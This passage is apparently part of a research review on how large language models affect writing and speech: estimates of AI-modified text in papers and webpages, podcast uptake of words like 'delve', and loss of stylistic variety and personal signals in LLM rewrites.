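
β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

The trend of 2018–2022 supplies an estimate of p_human, but nobody can observe p_LLM. It can't exceed 1, however, and a larger p_LLM makes β smaller. Setting it to 1 therefore gives the lowest β that fits the data:

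β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. The 17-point gap is a lower bound on the share of abstracts modified by AI, but it leaves out the third of AI-modified abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Accounting for them raises the bound to 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

The bound depends on which marker words are counted. If the words are too few or too rare, many AI-modified papers contain none of them, which lowers the bound. The 200 rarest markers, for example, give only 11% for December 2025. If there are too many words, nearly every human-written paper contains one, so the denominator approaches zero, which magnifies small errors. Holzwarth and colleagues tried 19 cutoffs, discarded those with large standard errors and kept the one with the highest bound. At that cutoff nearly all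 papers contain a marker word, so p_LLM is probably close to 1, and they treat the bound as an estimate of β itself. In simulations the procedure came within two percentage points of the true value. But the simulations hold human word use constant, so they don't test the assumption that the old trend still describes human writing in 2025.

Applied to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, the method gives 19% of full papers for 2023, 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025 alone. A long text gives an LLM more chances to leave a marker word than a short one does, so the researchers also drew a random passage of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, from each section. These are their estimates for December 2025:

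| Part of the paper | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

Passages from the Discussion, where authors interpret their findings, were about twice as likely to show signs of LLM use as passages from the Methods. The bottom row is the most important for interpreting the headline figure. Nearly nine in ten papers contain some AI-modified text, but a random passage from a paper has only a 40% chance of showing signs of it.

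Differences between countries are just as large. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate is 85% for papers from South Korea, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest of the world. The obvious explanation is that non-native speakers use AI more for translation and language editing, though part of the gap may be due to native speakers deleting more of the markers.

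Papers from outside English-speaking countries also caught up in their use of the marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues found at least one of a fixed set of 251 words in 79% of these papers in 2022, compared with 92% of papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the figures were 95% and 96%, a change they call strong linguistic convergence. The gap had to shrink as both figures approached 100%, but this ceiling doesn't fully explain the catch-up. The share of papers without any of the words fell from 21% to 5% outside English-speaking countries and from 8% to 4% within them, so the ratio between the two shares fell from 2.6 to 1.25. These results show the two groups growing closer in their use of 251 words, but not whether papers within either group became more alike.

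### Detectors and the web

A researcher can estimate the prevalence of AI text by running a detector on each text and counting the labels, but the count then includes the detector's mistakes. Liang reports that seven early detectors mislabeled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors labeled far fewer of them as AI-generated, even though an AI had now edited them.

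One remedy is to measure a detector's false alarm rate on text from before LLMs were common. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of older Wikipedia articles. The detectors then flagged over 5% of new English articles, at least 4 percentage points more than false alarms can explain.

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center applied a newer detector to the web. They drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public web archive, from January 2021 to July 2026. They scored each page from 0 to 1 with Open Pangram, a free model from Pangram, and treated scores of 0.2 or more as signs of AI writing or editing. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. Many pages in the sample are older than ChatGPT, and among pages with a publication date after its release, the share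 was 35%. However, only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random subset of the web.

In snapshots from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of pages, and presumably almost all of those were false alarms. To correct for them, write π for the true share of AI-modified pages, s for the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI-modified pages it flags) and f for its false-positive rate (the share of human-written pages it flags). Then:

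flagged share = π·s + (1 − π)·f

π = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If the detector never missed an AI-modified page, s would be 1, and the corrected figure for July 2026 would be 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%. But Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put Open Pangram's sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text at about 72%. With that value, the corrected figure is 0.09/0.71, or 12.7%, and the 35% for dated pages becomes 48%. So misses affect this detector's figures more than false alarms do, and the raw figures are probably too low. These corrections are rough because sensitivity depends on the cutoff score, and Visokay and colleagues did not use Pew's.

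Visokay and colleagues applied a fuller correction to 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive. They estimate that 24% of webpages, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The English-only share is more than three times Pew's raw figure for the month before, from the same detector. Part of the difference comes from correcting for AI text that the detector missed. Their cutoff was also looser and flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% for Pew's. They also dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which were 42% of the pages in the archive. If Pew's sample included such pages and few of them contained AI text, its share would be lower. For example, if none of the dropped pages contained AI text, a share of 32.8% among the remaining 58% would be 19% of all pages.

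Subtracting the same false-positive rate for all pages can mislead, because the rate varies by type of page. Before 2022, Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Without a separate correction, many of these pages would seem to contain AI text years before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues confirmed that the early flags were errors by running Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pre-2022 pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

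Their weakest figure is the 17% for pages with no English. The detector caught only about 36% of the AI text in tests on 2023-era models in a few languages, so the correction multiplies the raw count by a large factor. Their stated range of 15.4% to 18.4% accounts for uncertainty about this detection rate, but not for possible unmeasured differences between the test texts and text on the web.

Both teams find AI text concentrated in certain parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 29.5% on .com pages and about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. The share is 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. These figures count every page equally, whether or not anyone visits it, so AI's share of what people read online may well be lower than 24%.

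Bestvater and colleagues also counted features that LLMs favor, on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words, averaged over half a year:

| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| AI-favored words | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

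Every feature rose, but at different times. The 27 AI-favored words, which include "delve" and "tapestry" but also "key" and "significant", doubled within a year and then leveled off. Over the next two years, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and em dashes doubled. Newer models may use the listed words less, or writers may have learned to delete them. Either way, a fixed word list eventually stops tracking AI use. The starting values are also unreliable, because few pages in early 2023 could have a publication date after November 2022.

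Estimates of AI use across a large collection don't justify a verdict on a single text. If LLMs wrote 5% of a set of texts, a detector that flags 72% of LLM-written texts and 1% of human-written texts would correctly flag 3.6% of the set and wrongly flag 0.95%. About one in five flagged texts would be human-written. Visokay and colleagues recount that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

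### Why estimates for similar texts disagree

Some of the largest gaps between estimates arise because studies count different things. An estimate that LLMs modified 10.6% of ICLR's review sentences could mean that ChatGPT wrote one review in ten or one sentence in ten of every review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the mixture model to each document separately and called a document AI-assisted if its estimated share exceeded 15%. By that standard, 26.65% of reviews and only 3.31% of papers at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the share at 77% for biomedical papers from the same year. Their study covers a different field, but it also uses a different standard, under which a single paragraph edited by an LLM can be enough for a paper to count.

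Readers mistake some published lower bounds for estimates. Kobak and colleagues' figure of 13.5% is a minimum, and Holzwarth and colleagues got 31% when they applied their tighter formula to abstracts from 2024. The sets of papers are not identical, but much of the increase comes from the formula rather than from a change in how scientists behave.

Estimates from mixture models depend on the reference text. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such estimates for computer-science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated AI use at 35% and the other at 18%, because the researchers had prompted different LLMs in different ways to produce their samples of AI writing. If scientists' real requests produce plainer text than a researcher's prompt does, the AI sample will overstate how often LLMs use the marker words, and the mixture model will underestimate how much text they modified.

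People's own vocabulary also changes, which makes every estimate based on word frequencies less reliable. The estimates would be too high if people picked up words such as "crucial" themselves, and too low if people avoided such words so as not to look like AI users. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing with AI. They also note that their results fit a 2025 survey in which over 70% of respondents used LLMs to help them write.

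The finding that scientists outside English-speaking countries rely heavily on LLMs is much more robust to changes in people's own writing habits than the figure for English-speaking countries. Outside those countries, 95% of papers from 2025 contained a marker word, and the published figures imply that the old trend predicted about 82%. If people's own habits had raised that share to 83%, the estimate would barely move. In English-speaking countries, 96% of papers contained a marker word and the trend predicted about 94%. Raising that share to 95% would lower the estimate from the reported 37% to 20% (0.01/0.05).

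Even an exact estimate of how much text AI has modified would not show whether people write more alike. LLMs could edit nearly every paper without making the arguments less varied, or they could write a small share of papers from one template. Duarte and colleagues had LLMs refine human-written reviews while keeping every judgment. The claims in the refined reviews were no more similar to those in AI-generated reviews than the original claims were. A count of AI-modified text would include the refined reviews, even though the reviewers' opinions of the papers stayed the same.

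## Whether people take up AI-favored words as their own

Uptake is a person's use of a model's words or ideas when no AI is helping. A count of "delve" in published text can't establish uptake, because the writer may have passed on a model's wording. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) likewise notes that the surplus of AI-favored words in abstracts comes both from text that a model drafted or edited and from text by people whose own vocabulary has changed.

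### Why rising counts in written text are not enough

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for AI-favored words in online news. To identify these words, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and had it write the rest. Juzek then compared 12 words of each continuation with the real second half to see which words the model overuses. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones.

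Juzek then tracked the 20 words that the model most overused in each language in the news itself. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more frequent in 26 of the 34 languages. The average change across all 34 was +15.1%, compared with −4.5% for words that the model and people use about equally often. The overused words' frequency rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese.

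Juzek calls the increase "uptake", but journalists may have pasted the words from a chatbot, and the data can't show how often. The collection contains shuffled sentences with no record of which site each came from, so a shift in the mix of news sites could also change the counts. Juzek describes the findings as correlational and notes that many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT.

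Liu (2026) ran into the same problem in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, a study of 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. Use of 56 AI-favored words rose about 14% above its earlier trend. Among 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, the largest rise was about 7%. The AI-favored words rose about 29% on the third of sites where users edited the fewest answers, and not at all on the most edited third. Perhaps fewer people used ChatGPT on the heavily edited sites, or perhaps users there edited its words out. Liu couldn't tell which, because there is no record of who used a model.

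### What 824,634 podcast episodes show

Unscripted speech removes most of this doubt, because people rarely use a chatbot to choose their words mid-conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of such speech. Its current version covers English-language podcasts from January 2017 to April 2026.

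They first scored how strongly ChatGPT prefers each word. They had three OpenAI models polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts that people had written, and computed the share p of abstracts containing the word before and after editing. Then:

GPT score = ln[p_AI / (1 − p_AI)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

A word scores about 4 if it appears in 1 of every 1,000 original abstracts and 50 of every 1,000 edited ones. The published scores are averages across models, requests and sources of text. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4.

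The researchers then screened the podcasts, keeping an episode only if ten minutes from its middle contained at least two speakers and four exchanges, and if an audio classifier rated the speech as spontaneous. They trained the classifier on 399 episodes that three people had rated by listening for fillers, corrections and hesitations, and it was about 90% accurate. They transcribed everything with one program rather than use YouTube's own transcripts, which show a sudden rise in "um" from about May 2020 that probably reflects new software and not a new habit. The final sample had 824,634 episodes with 737,083 hours of talk.

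To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared, Yakura and colleagues used synthetic control, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other words:

1. Set aside words that ChatGPT may have affected. These are the 20 closest in meaning to "delve" and the half of the vocabulary with GPT scores furthest from zero.
2. From the rest, pick the 100 words whose monthly frequencies moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
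3. Give each a weight, so that no weight is negative, all of them add up to 1, and the weighted average follows "delve" as closely as possible up to the release.
4. Extend the weighted average past the release with the same weights, and compare "delve" with it.

For science and technology podcasts, the mix of words used as a comparison for "delve" was mostly "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). These words work as a comparison, whatever their meanings, because their combined frequency had moved like that of "delve" for six years.

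The researchers then repeated the procedure for each of the 100 other words, as if ChatGPT had favored that word instead. After the release, none diverged from its comparison as much as "delve" did, relative to how closely each word and its comparison had matched before. That gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below the comparison, with 95% intervals in brackets. The general sample isn't limited to any topic.

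| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise is clear in science and technology, borderline in business and education, and absent or too small to detect elsewhere.

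One weakness is that the word "dose" makes up a fifth of the comparison. People presumably said it more during the COVID-19 pandemic and less afterwards. If its frequency halved after 2022, the comparison would drop by about 13%, which would make "delve" look about 15% more common even if its use hadn't changed. However, the rate of "delve" per word spoken also rose by about half in science and technology podcasts, so a falling comparison can't be the main reason for the 44%. The late figures are less certain, because they rely on a mix fitted to data from before December 2022 and only the general sample's interval excludes zero.

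The pattern extends beyond "delve". Yakura and colleagues ran the analysis on 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts and looked at the 36 with the highest GPT scores. Relative to their comparisons, 28 of these rose (13 clearly) and 8 fell (2 clearly). On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7% a year faster after ChatGPT's release than before it, while the increase for random sets of 36 words would rarely exceed 3%. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated after "delve" had declined. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

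These figures describe movement toward the model's vocabulary. They don't show that speakers became more alike, because nobody measured how much individual speakers differ.

### A smaller study with mixed results

Anderson and colleagues compared conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Their sample contained 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from each period. Of 20 AI-favored words, 14 became more common and 6 less common. Only seven of these changes were individually statistically significant: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant" rose, and "realm" and "crucial" fell.

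As a group, the words did become more common. The researchers took the logarithm of each word's later frequency divided by its earlier one and averaged the results, giving more weight to words with more reliable counts. The average was 0.210, equivalent to a rise of about 23% (p < 0.001). For 87 synonyms of AI-favored words, the average was 0.033, a rise of about 3% that could be due to chance.

The 23% figure makes the change in speech look larger than it was, because the researchers capped the weights to keep very common words from dominating. Their published rates add up to 214 uses of the 20 words per million words of speech before 2022 and 223 after, an increase of only 4%. "Align" alone accounts for about three-quarters of that increase. Large percentage increases in rare words such as "boast" add little to the total, and declines in common words such as "crucial" offset much of the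 other gains.

The two podcast studies found similar increases in the use of "delve", 47% in Anderson and colleagues' study and 44% in the larger one. They seem to disagree because Anderson and colleagues recorded too few uses for their result to be statistically significant, roughly 30 before 2022 and 50 after. Even after the rise, speakers said "delve" only about once in 230,000 words.

The studies conflict on "crucial" and "groundbreaking". Both words rose relative to their comparisons in the larger study. In the smaller one, "crucial" became 25% less common and "groundbreaking" 41% less common, although the fall in "groundbreaking" could be chance. The conflict may be partly because a word can become rarer and still gain on a comparison that is falling faster. The makeup of the smaller sample also changed. Lex Fridman's technology-heavy show supplied about 21% of the words before 2022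 and 31% after, because its episodes got longer.

### Other explanations for the rise

Many AI-favored words were becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. Anderson and colleagues suggest that some may have reached the stage when a word spreads quickly, as "awesome" and "touch base" did in the mid-2000s. In that case, LLMs would have amplified a trend that people started.

Synthetic control addresses this in part, because the comparison has to match a word's earlier trend. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the test as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, all at least 18 months before the real release. On average, use of the 36 words did not accelerate at any of those dates, but it clearly did at the real one. Any other explanation would have to account for why words with nothing in common except ChatGPT's preference for them accelerated together at that time.

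Changes in what people talk about explain some shifts in word use better than others. Anderson and colleagues point out that "align" may have risen because people talk more about aligning AI with human values. In the larger study, "pandemic" and "vaccine" fell sharply after 2022, and "GPU" and "Python" rose with interest in machine learning. These changes were unrelated to the words ChatGPT tends to use. New topics are a less obvious explanation for increased use of "meticulous".

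Scripted passages are a more serious concern. Podcasts contain advertisements and prepared introductions, and hosts may read questions that an LLM helped write. Yakura and colleagues screened only the middle of each episode, but their word counts appear to cover whole episodes, which last 54 minutes on average. If a host read "today we delve into the history of salt" from an AI-written introduction, the counts would include that "delve" even if the conversation that followed was unscripted.

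Such passages could account for the rise even if they are rare. Suppose that one in ten uses of "delve" before ChatGPT came from a script. If only those uses increased, they would have to become 5.4 times as common to raise the total by 44%. Kobak and colleagues found "delves" in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected, so an increase of that size in scripts is conceivable. Anderson and colleagues also found scripted segments hard to remove, though they judged that these segments made up a small part of each episode. Counting only words from the screened part of each episode would help show whether scripts explain the rise.

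People also copy words from one another. A podcaster may pick up "delve" from an article that ChatGPT edited, or from a colleague who never uses AI but who picked it up from someone who uses ChatGPT daily. Copying between people can therefore spread an influence that began with a model. Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers who copy their neighbors. A single source that always used the same word and spoke to a small share of them also shifted the usage of speakers who had no contact with it. Because the simulation assumes that people copy one another, it shows only that indirect spread is possible.

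To separate these routes, researchers would have to follow the same speakers over time and record how much AI-written language they encounter. Anderson and colleagues describe such a study but consider it extremely difficult.

### What people say after talking to a chatbot

An experiment can at least test whether a chatbot's wording changes what a person says afterwards. Yakura and colleagues recruited 500 people online and analyzed data from 496. Each person played 12 rounds of a game in which they questioned a chatbot to work out which of six pictures was the target, then described that picture aloud. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, the chatbot had secret instructions to use only one word, such as "mug" for some players and "cup" for others, even if the player used the other.

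The players then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. After that, with no chatbot present, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, though a description could contain both words or neither. When asked to choose between the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

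Each player heard a randomly chosen variant, so existing preferences can't explain the difference. The chatbot's wording changed what people said a few minutes later without the chatbot's help, which is uptake in a literal sense.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Yakura and colleagues interpret it as entrenchment, in which repeated exposure strengthens a word in long-term memory. But the final descriptions came from the same kind of game, and players had already used the chatbot's variant in 61% of their own descriptions during the game, so some may have been repeating themselves as much as the chatbot. The words were also everyday synonyms they already knew. A test a week later, in an unrelated conversation, would better show whether "mug" had become their usual word.

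People also copy words from human partners, and the experiment had no group that played with a person. Yakura and colleagues say that their effect is comparable in size to those in studies of human dialogue. If so, people may be no more likely to pick up a word from a chatbot than from a friend. The difference is that one model can use the same word in conversations with millions of people.

Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, had 78 university students of German play a spot-the-difference game with a classmate and with a voice-based AI. The AI introduced an average of 80 words that the student hadn't yet used, compared with 36 for the classmate. Students reused 9% of the AI's words and 16% of the classmate's. After the researchers accounted for how many new words students heard and how much they spoke, the difference between partners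 was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

In grammar, by contrast, students more often reused constructions they had just heard when talking with the AI than with classmates, even when the researchers equalized the amount of input. This is probably because the AI spoke in complete, regular sentences, while classmates' speech had fragments and restarts. However, language learners may be unusually ready to borrow from a fluent partner, and the study measured reuse within a single session, not lasting learning.

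### Why "delve" fell again

In scientific writing, "delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). Either writers began to avoid it or the models stopped producing it.

Geng and Trotta (2025) argue in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that writers avoid words known as signs of ChatGPT. In the abstracts of about 1.3 million preprints (papers that researchers post online themselves), "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified such words. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favors but which drew less attention, kept rising. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, too late to have started the decline, though other researchers had attributed it to that model.

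The timing is suggestive, but changes in the models could also explain the decline in "delve". Yakura and colleagues measured how editing by each model changes the odds that an abstract contains the word. GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds by about 380, the version of GPT-4-turbo that OpenAI released on April 9, 2024 by 100, and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5, from August 2025, reduced them to 0.7 times their original value. So by April 2024 some writers had a model that used "delve" less often, and later models could have removed the word from papers without writers trying to avoid it.

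When people edit AI drafts, they remove some well-known signs of AI but leave most in. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who tried to make LLM-written drafts match their own style deleted 23% of the 254 em dashes and only occasionally removed words associated with AI. None of the drafts contained "delve", so participants had no instances to remove. Writers can also tell a model to avoid certain words. When Geng and Trotta told a model not to use "intricate" and three other words while revising abstracts, those words became less common but didn't disappear.

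The switch to newer models can explain why people stopped picking up "delve" in speech, but it less easily explains why they would say it less than they did before ChatGPT. Without new exposure, usage should drift back to its old level. A drop below that level suggests that some people avoid the word, including some who used it before ChatGPT. Such avoidance could explain why the general sample ended up 35% below its comparison without a clear rise beforehand, since people can learn that a word sounds like AI without ever having adopted it.

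Publicity doesn't predict every case, though. In spring 2024, researchers also named "meticulous" and "showcasing" as signs of ChatGPT, yet "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more frequent than before in podcasts. Perhaps few podcasters read those papers, while "delve" became notorious in the press and on social media. People who drop a word because it sounds like AI have also changed how they speak because of AI. So when a word returns to its old frequency, some people may have taken it up while others gave it up.

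## Variety of style and the traces of the writer

A word such as "delve" is one small part of a writer's style, which is how the writer expresses a given content. In one set of LLM rewrites of a story, the straps that hold the narrator to a chair "squeaked as I tried to break free" in the plain version and "produced a faint squeak during attempted movement" in the academic one. Both describe the same event, but most readers would imagine two different narrators. Psychologists, employers and forum moderators infer a writer's background, personality or mood from such differences.

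Researchers who study style have to hold content fixed, and no method does so completely. They can have a model rewrite a text and check that the meaning survived. They can give everyone the same writing task, though two people asked about their favorite food may name different dishes. Or they can count only function words, such as "of" and "the", which reveal little about the topic.

The rewrites above come from Sourati and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 and covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. The researchers tracked real writing over time in about 778,000 of these texts, which are stories from Reddit, local news from the site Patch, and abstracts of computer-science preprints. In the rest of the study, they had LLMs rewrite texts by people. Those experiments show how a model changes a text, but not how often people ask for such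 rewrites or accept them.

### What rewriting does to variety

For the first experiment, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 preprint abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five features:

- the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same
- the entropy of its vocabulary, which is higher when the text uses many words about equally often
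- the type-token ratio, or distinct words divided by total words
- the number of words that occur only once
- the average distance between grammatically linked words.

They then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting. With three models, two main requests ("rephrase" and "use the best syntax and grammar") and two kinds of text, there were 12 comparisons. Variance fell significantly in ten of them, by a reported 21–50%. The largest drop came when Llama rephrased Reddit stories. But when Llama corrected the syntax of abstracts, variance rose by 23%. The effect also depended on the kind of text. All six combinations of model and request reduced variance in speeches from the US Congress, but none had a clear effect on people's written reactions to news stories.

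The rewrites mostly preserved the meaning of the originals. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95. That figure is hard to judge alone, because some encoders produce high scores even for unrelated texts. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated almost all the pairs as differing only in minor details.

As in the bus-lane example, a population can become more varied when only some of its members use a model, even if the model narrows the texts it rewrites. Suppose a share a of texts go through an LLM. Write V₁ for the variance among the untouched texts, V₂ for the variance among the rewritten ones, and d for the gap between the two averages. Then:

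total variance = (1 − a)V₁ + aV₂ + a(1 − a)d²

Suppose the original texts have a variance (V₁) of 1, rewriting cuts variance by 30% and moves the average by one standard deviation, and half of all texts are rewritten. The total variance is then 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.10. Variety across the population has grown by 10% because the population now contains two distinct styles. The total would fall to 0.70 only if everyone used the model. The experiments therefore can't replace measurements of what people publish.

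### Whether real writing has become less varied

Sourati and colleagues computed the monthly variance of the same five features from January 2018 to November 2023 for Patch and to November 2024 for the other two sources. They fitted an interrupted time series model to each source. After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three. In preprint abstracts, it was already falling before the release. Variance in Patch also dropped sharply at the release itself, which is too early for many local reporters to have adopted ChatGPT.

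They also tested whether AI use predicts the decline. A Granger test checks whether adding the past values of one series improves forecasts of another that are based on its own past. The share of texts that a detector labeled as AI-written helped predict variance up to five months later in the abstracts and up to 20 months later on Reddit, but did not clearly do so for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test fits 41 coefficients to only 62 usable months.

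Changes in text length can also distort the time series, the same problem that produced the false Reddit finding about conservatives. Type-token ratio falls as a text grows, while entropy and the number of words used once tend to rise. Suppose a 200-word story has a ratio of 0.6 and a 1,000-word story by the same writer has a ratio of 0.4. If a forum starts with equal numbers of each and then switches entirely to 600-word stories, the variance of the ratio falls from 0.01 to about zero, though nobody's style has changed. Sourati and colleagues dropped Reddit stories of under 200 words but describe no other adjustment for length. Rewriting can cause the same problem if a model shortens long texts more than short ones.

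The variance of all five features shrank, including the distance between linked words, which depends less directly on text length. This partly answers the concern that text length explains the decline. Length can still affect that feature's variance, though, because averages over longer texts vary less. Repeating the analysis on passages of equal length would show how much of the decline remains.

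Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, did match for length when measuring vocabulary variety. They analyzed all 14,262 papers that CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, published between 1982 and 2026. Vocabulary variety was 18.9% higher in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023, while sentence length varied within papers as much as before. They conclude that CHI writing did not become more uniform and that this contradicts Sourati and colleagues.

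The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A paper with a varied vocabulary can still resemble every other paper, and if all authors adopt the same wide vocabulary, average variety rises while the spread between papers falls. Sourati and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, the monthly averages of their features rose and the variances shrank. Most of the CHI results therefore show a shift but do not establish whether papers became more alike.

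One measure in the CHI study does compare papers with one another, by counting the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two of them. For each year, Kosch and colleagues averaged this share over 60 draws of 25 papers, with each paper cut to its first 2,000 words. The share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The timing does not fit ChatGPT, since the rise began in 2021 and authors submitted the first papers that could have used it in September 2023. An earlier version of the series showed a decline because the researchers had mistakenly counted the publisher's copyright notice as shared prose.

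The style of CHI papers has certainly changed. A classifier using only function words could distinguish papers published in 2024–2026 from those of the previous three years. Given one paper from each period, it would identify the later one 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar split at 2014. But words had begun getting longer in 2021 or 2022, and CHI dropped its page limits in 2021. The conference also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors, and the study does not follow individual authors over time. Its best-supported conclusion is that style was already changing before LLMs arrived and then changed faster. It is still unclear whether CHI papers now differ less from one another. Measuring the variance of vocabulary across each year's papers would test this directly.

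### What a rewrite hides about its writer

Loss of variety matters most when the variation carried information. To test this, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose traits they knew from records or questionnaires: 710 members of Congress, 2,348 students who had taken a personality test, and 57 online workers who had taken an empathy test. They trained classifiers to predict the traits from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on LLM rewrites. (A similar test covered moral values.)

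The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a classifier finds more members of each class and mislabels fewer others. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of the original advantage over guessing that was lost.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
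| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the average loss as six percentage points. That is a large part of what the classifiers could detect, because they were not very accurate to begin with.

Sourati and colleagues also looked at individual cues that psychologists rely on. In the original speeches, women used more negative-emotion words than men. Rewriting shrank that difference by almost two-thirds, to a size that could be due to chance. It did not weaken the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism. Some of the reported losses are less convincing. Nature Asia lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among the weakened ones, but the correlation was already tiny and fell only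 from 0.064 to 0.055, which put it below the threshold for statistical significance.

A classifier trained only on original texts can fail on rewritten ones because the trait now shows in different words, which a classifier could learn, or because the rewrite removed the evidence of it. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, distinguish these cases by training a second classifier on polished text. They studied moods and attitudes in single messages rather than lasting traits, using messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Four small open models polished each message when given the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

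After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, the correlation between the classifier's toxicity scores and the human ratings fell from 0.830 to 0.345. Training the classifier on polished text raised the correlation only to 0.533, which recovers 39% of the loss. A classifier of this kind could not recover the rest, because mildly rude and openly hostile messages had become nearly the same text. For example, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

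Chen and Chen compare Llama's polishing to an audio compressor, which turns down loud sounds more than quiet ones. Each one-point increase in the original's toxicity score raised the polished version's score by 0.59 among the less toxic messages, but by only 0.06 among the more toxic ones. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. People express hostility partly through both. Irony, sentiment and topic barely changed.

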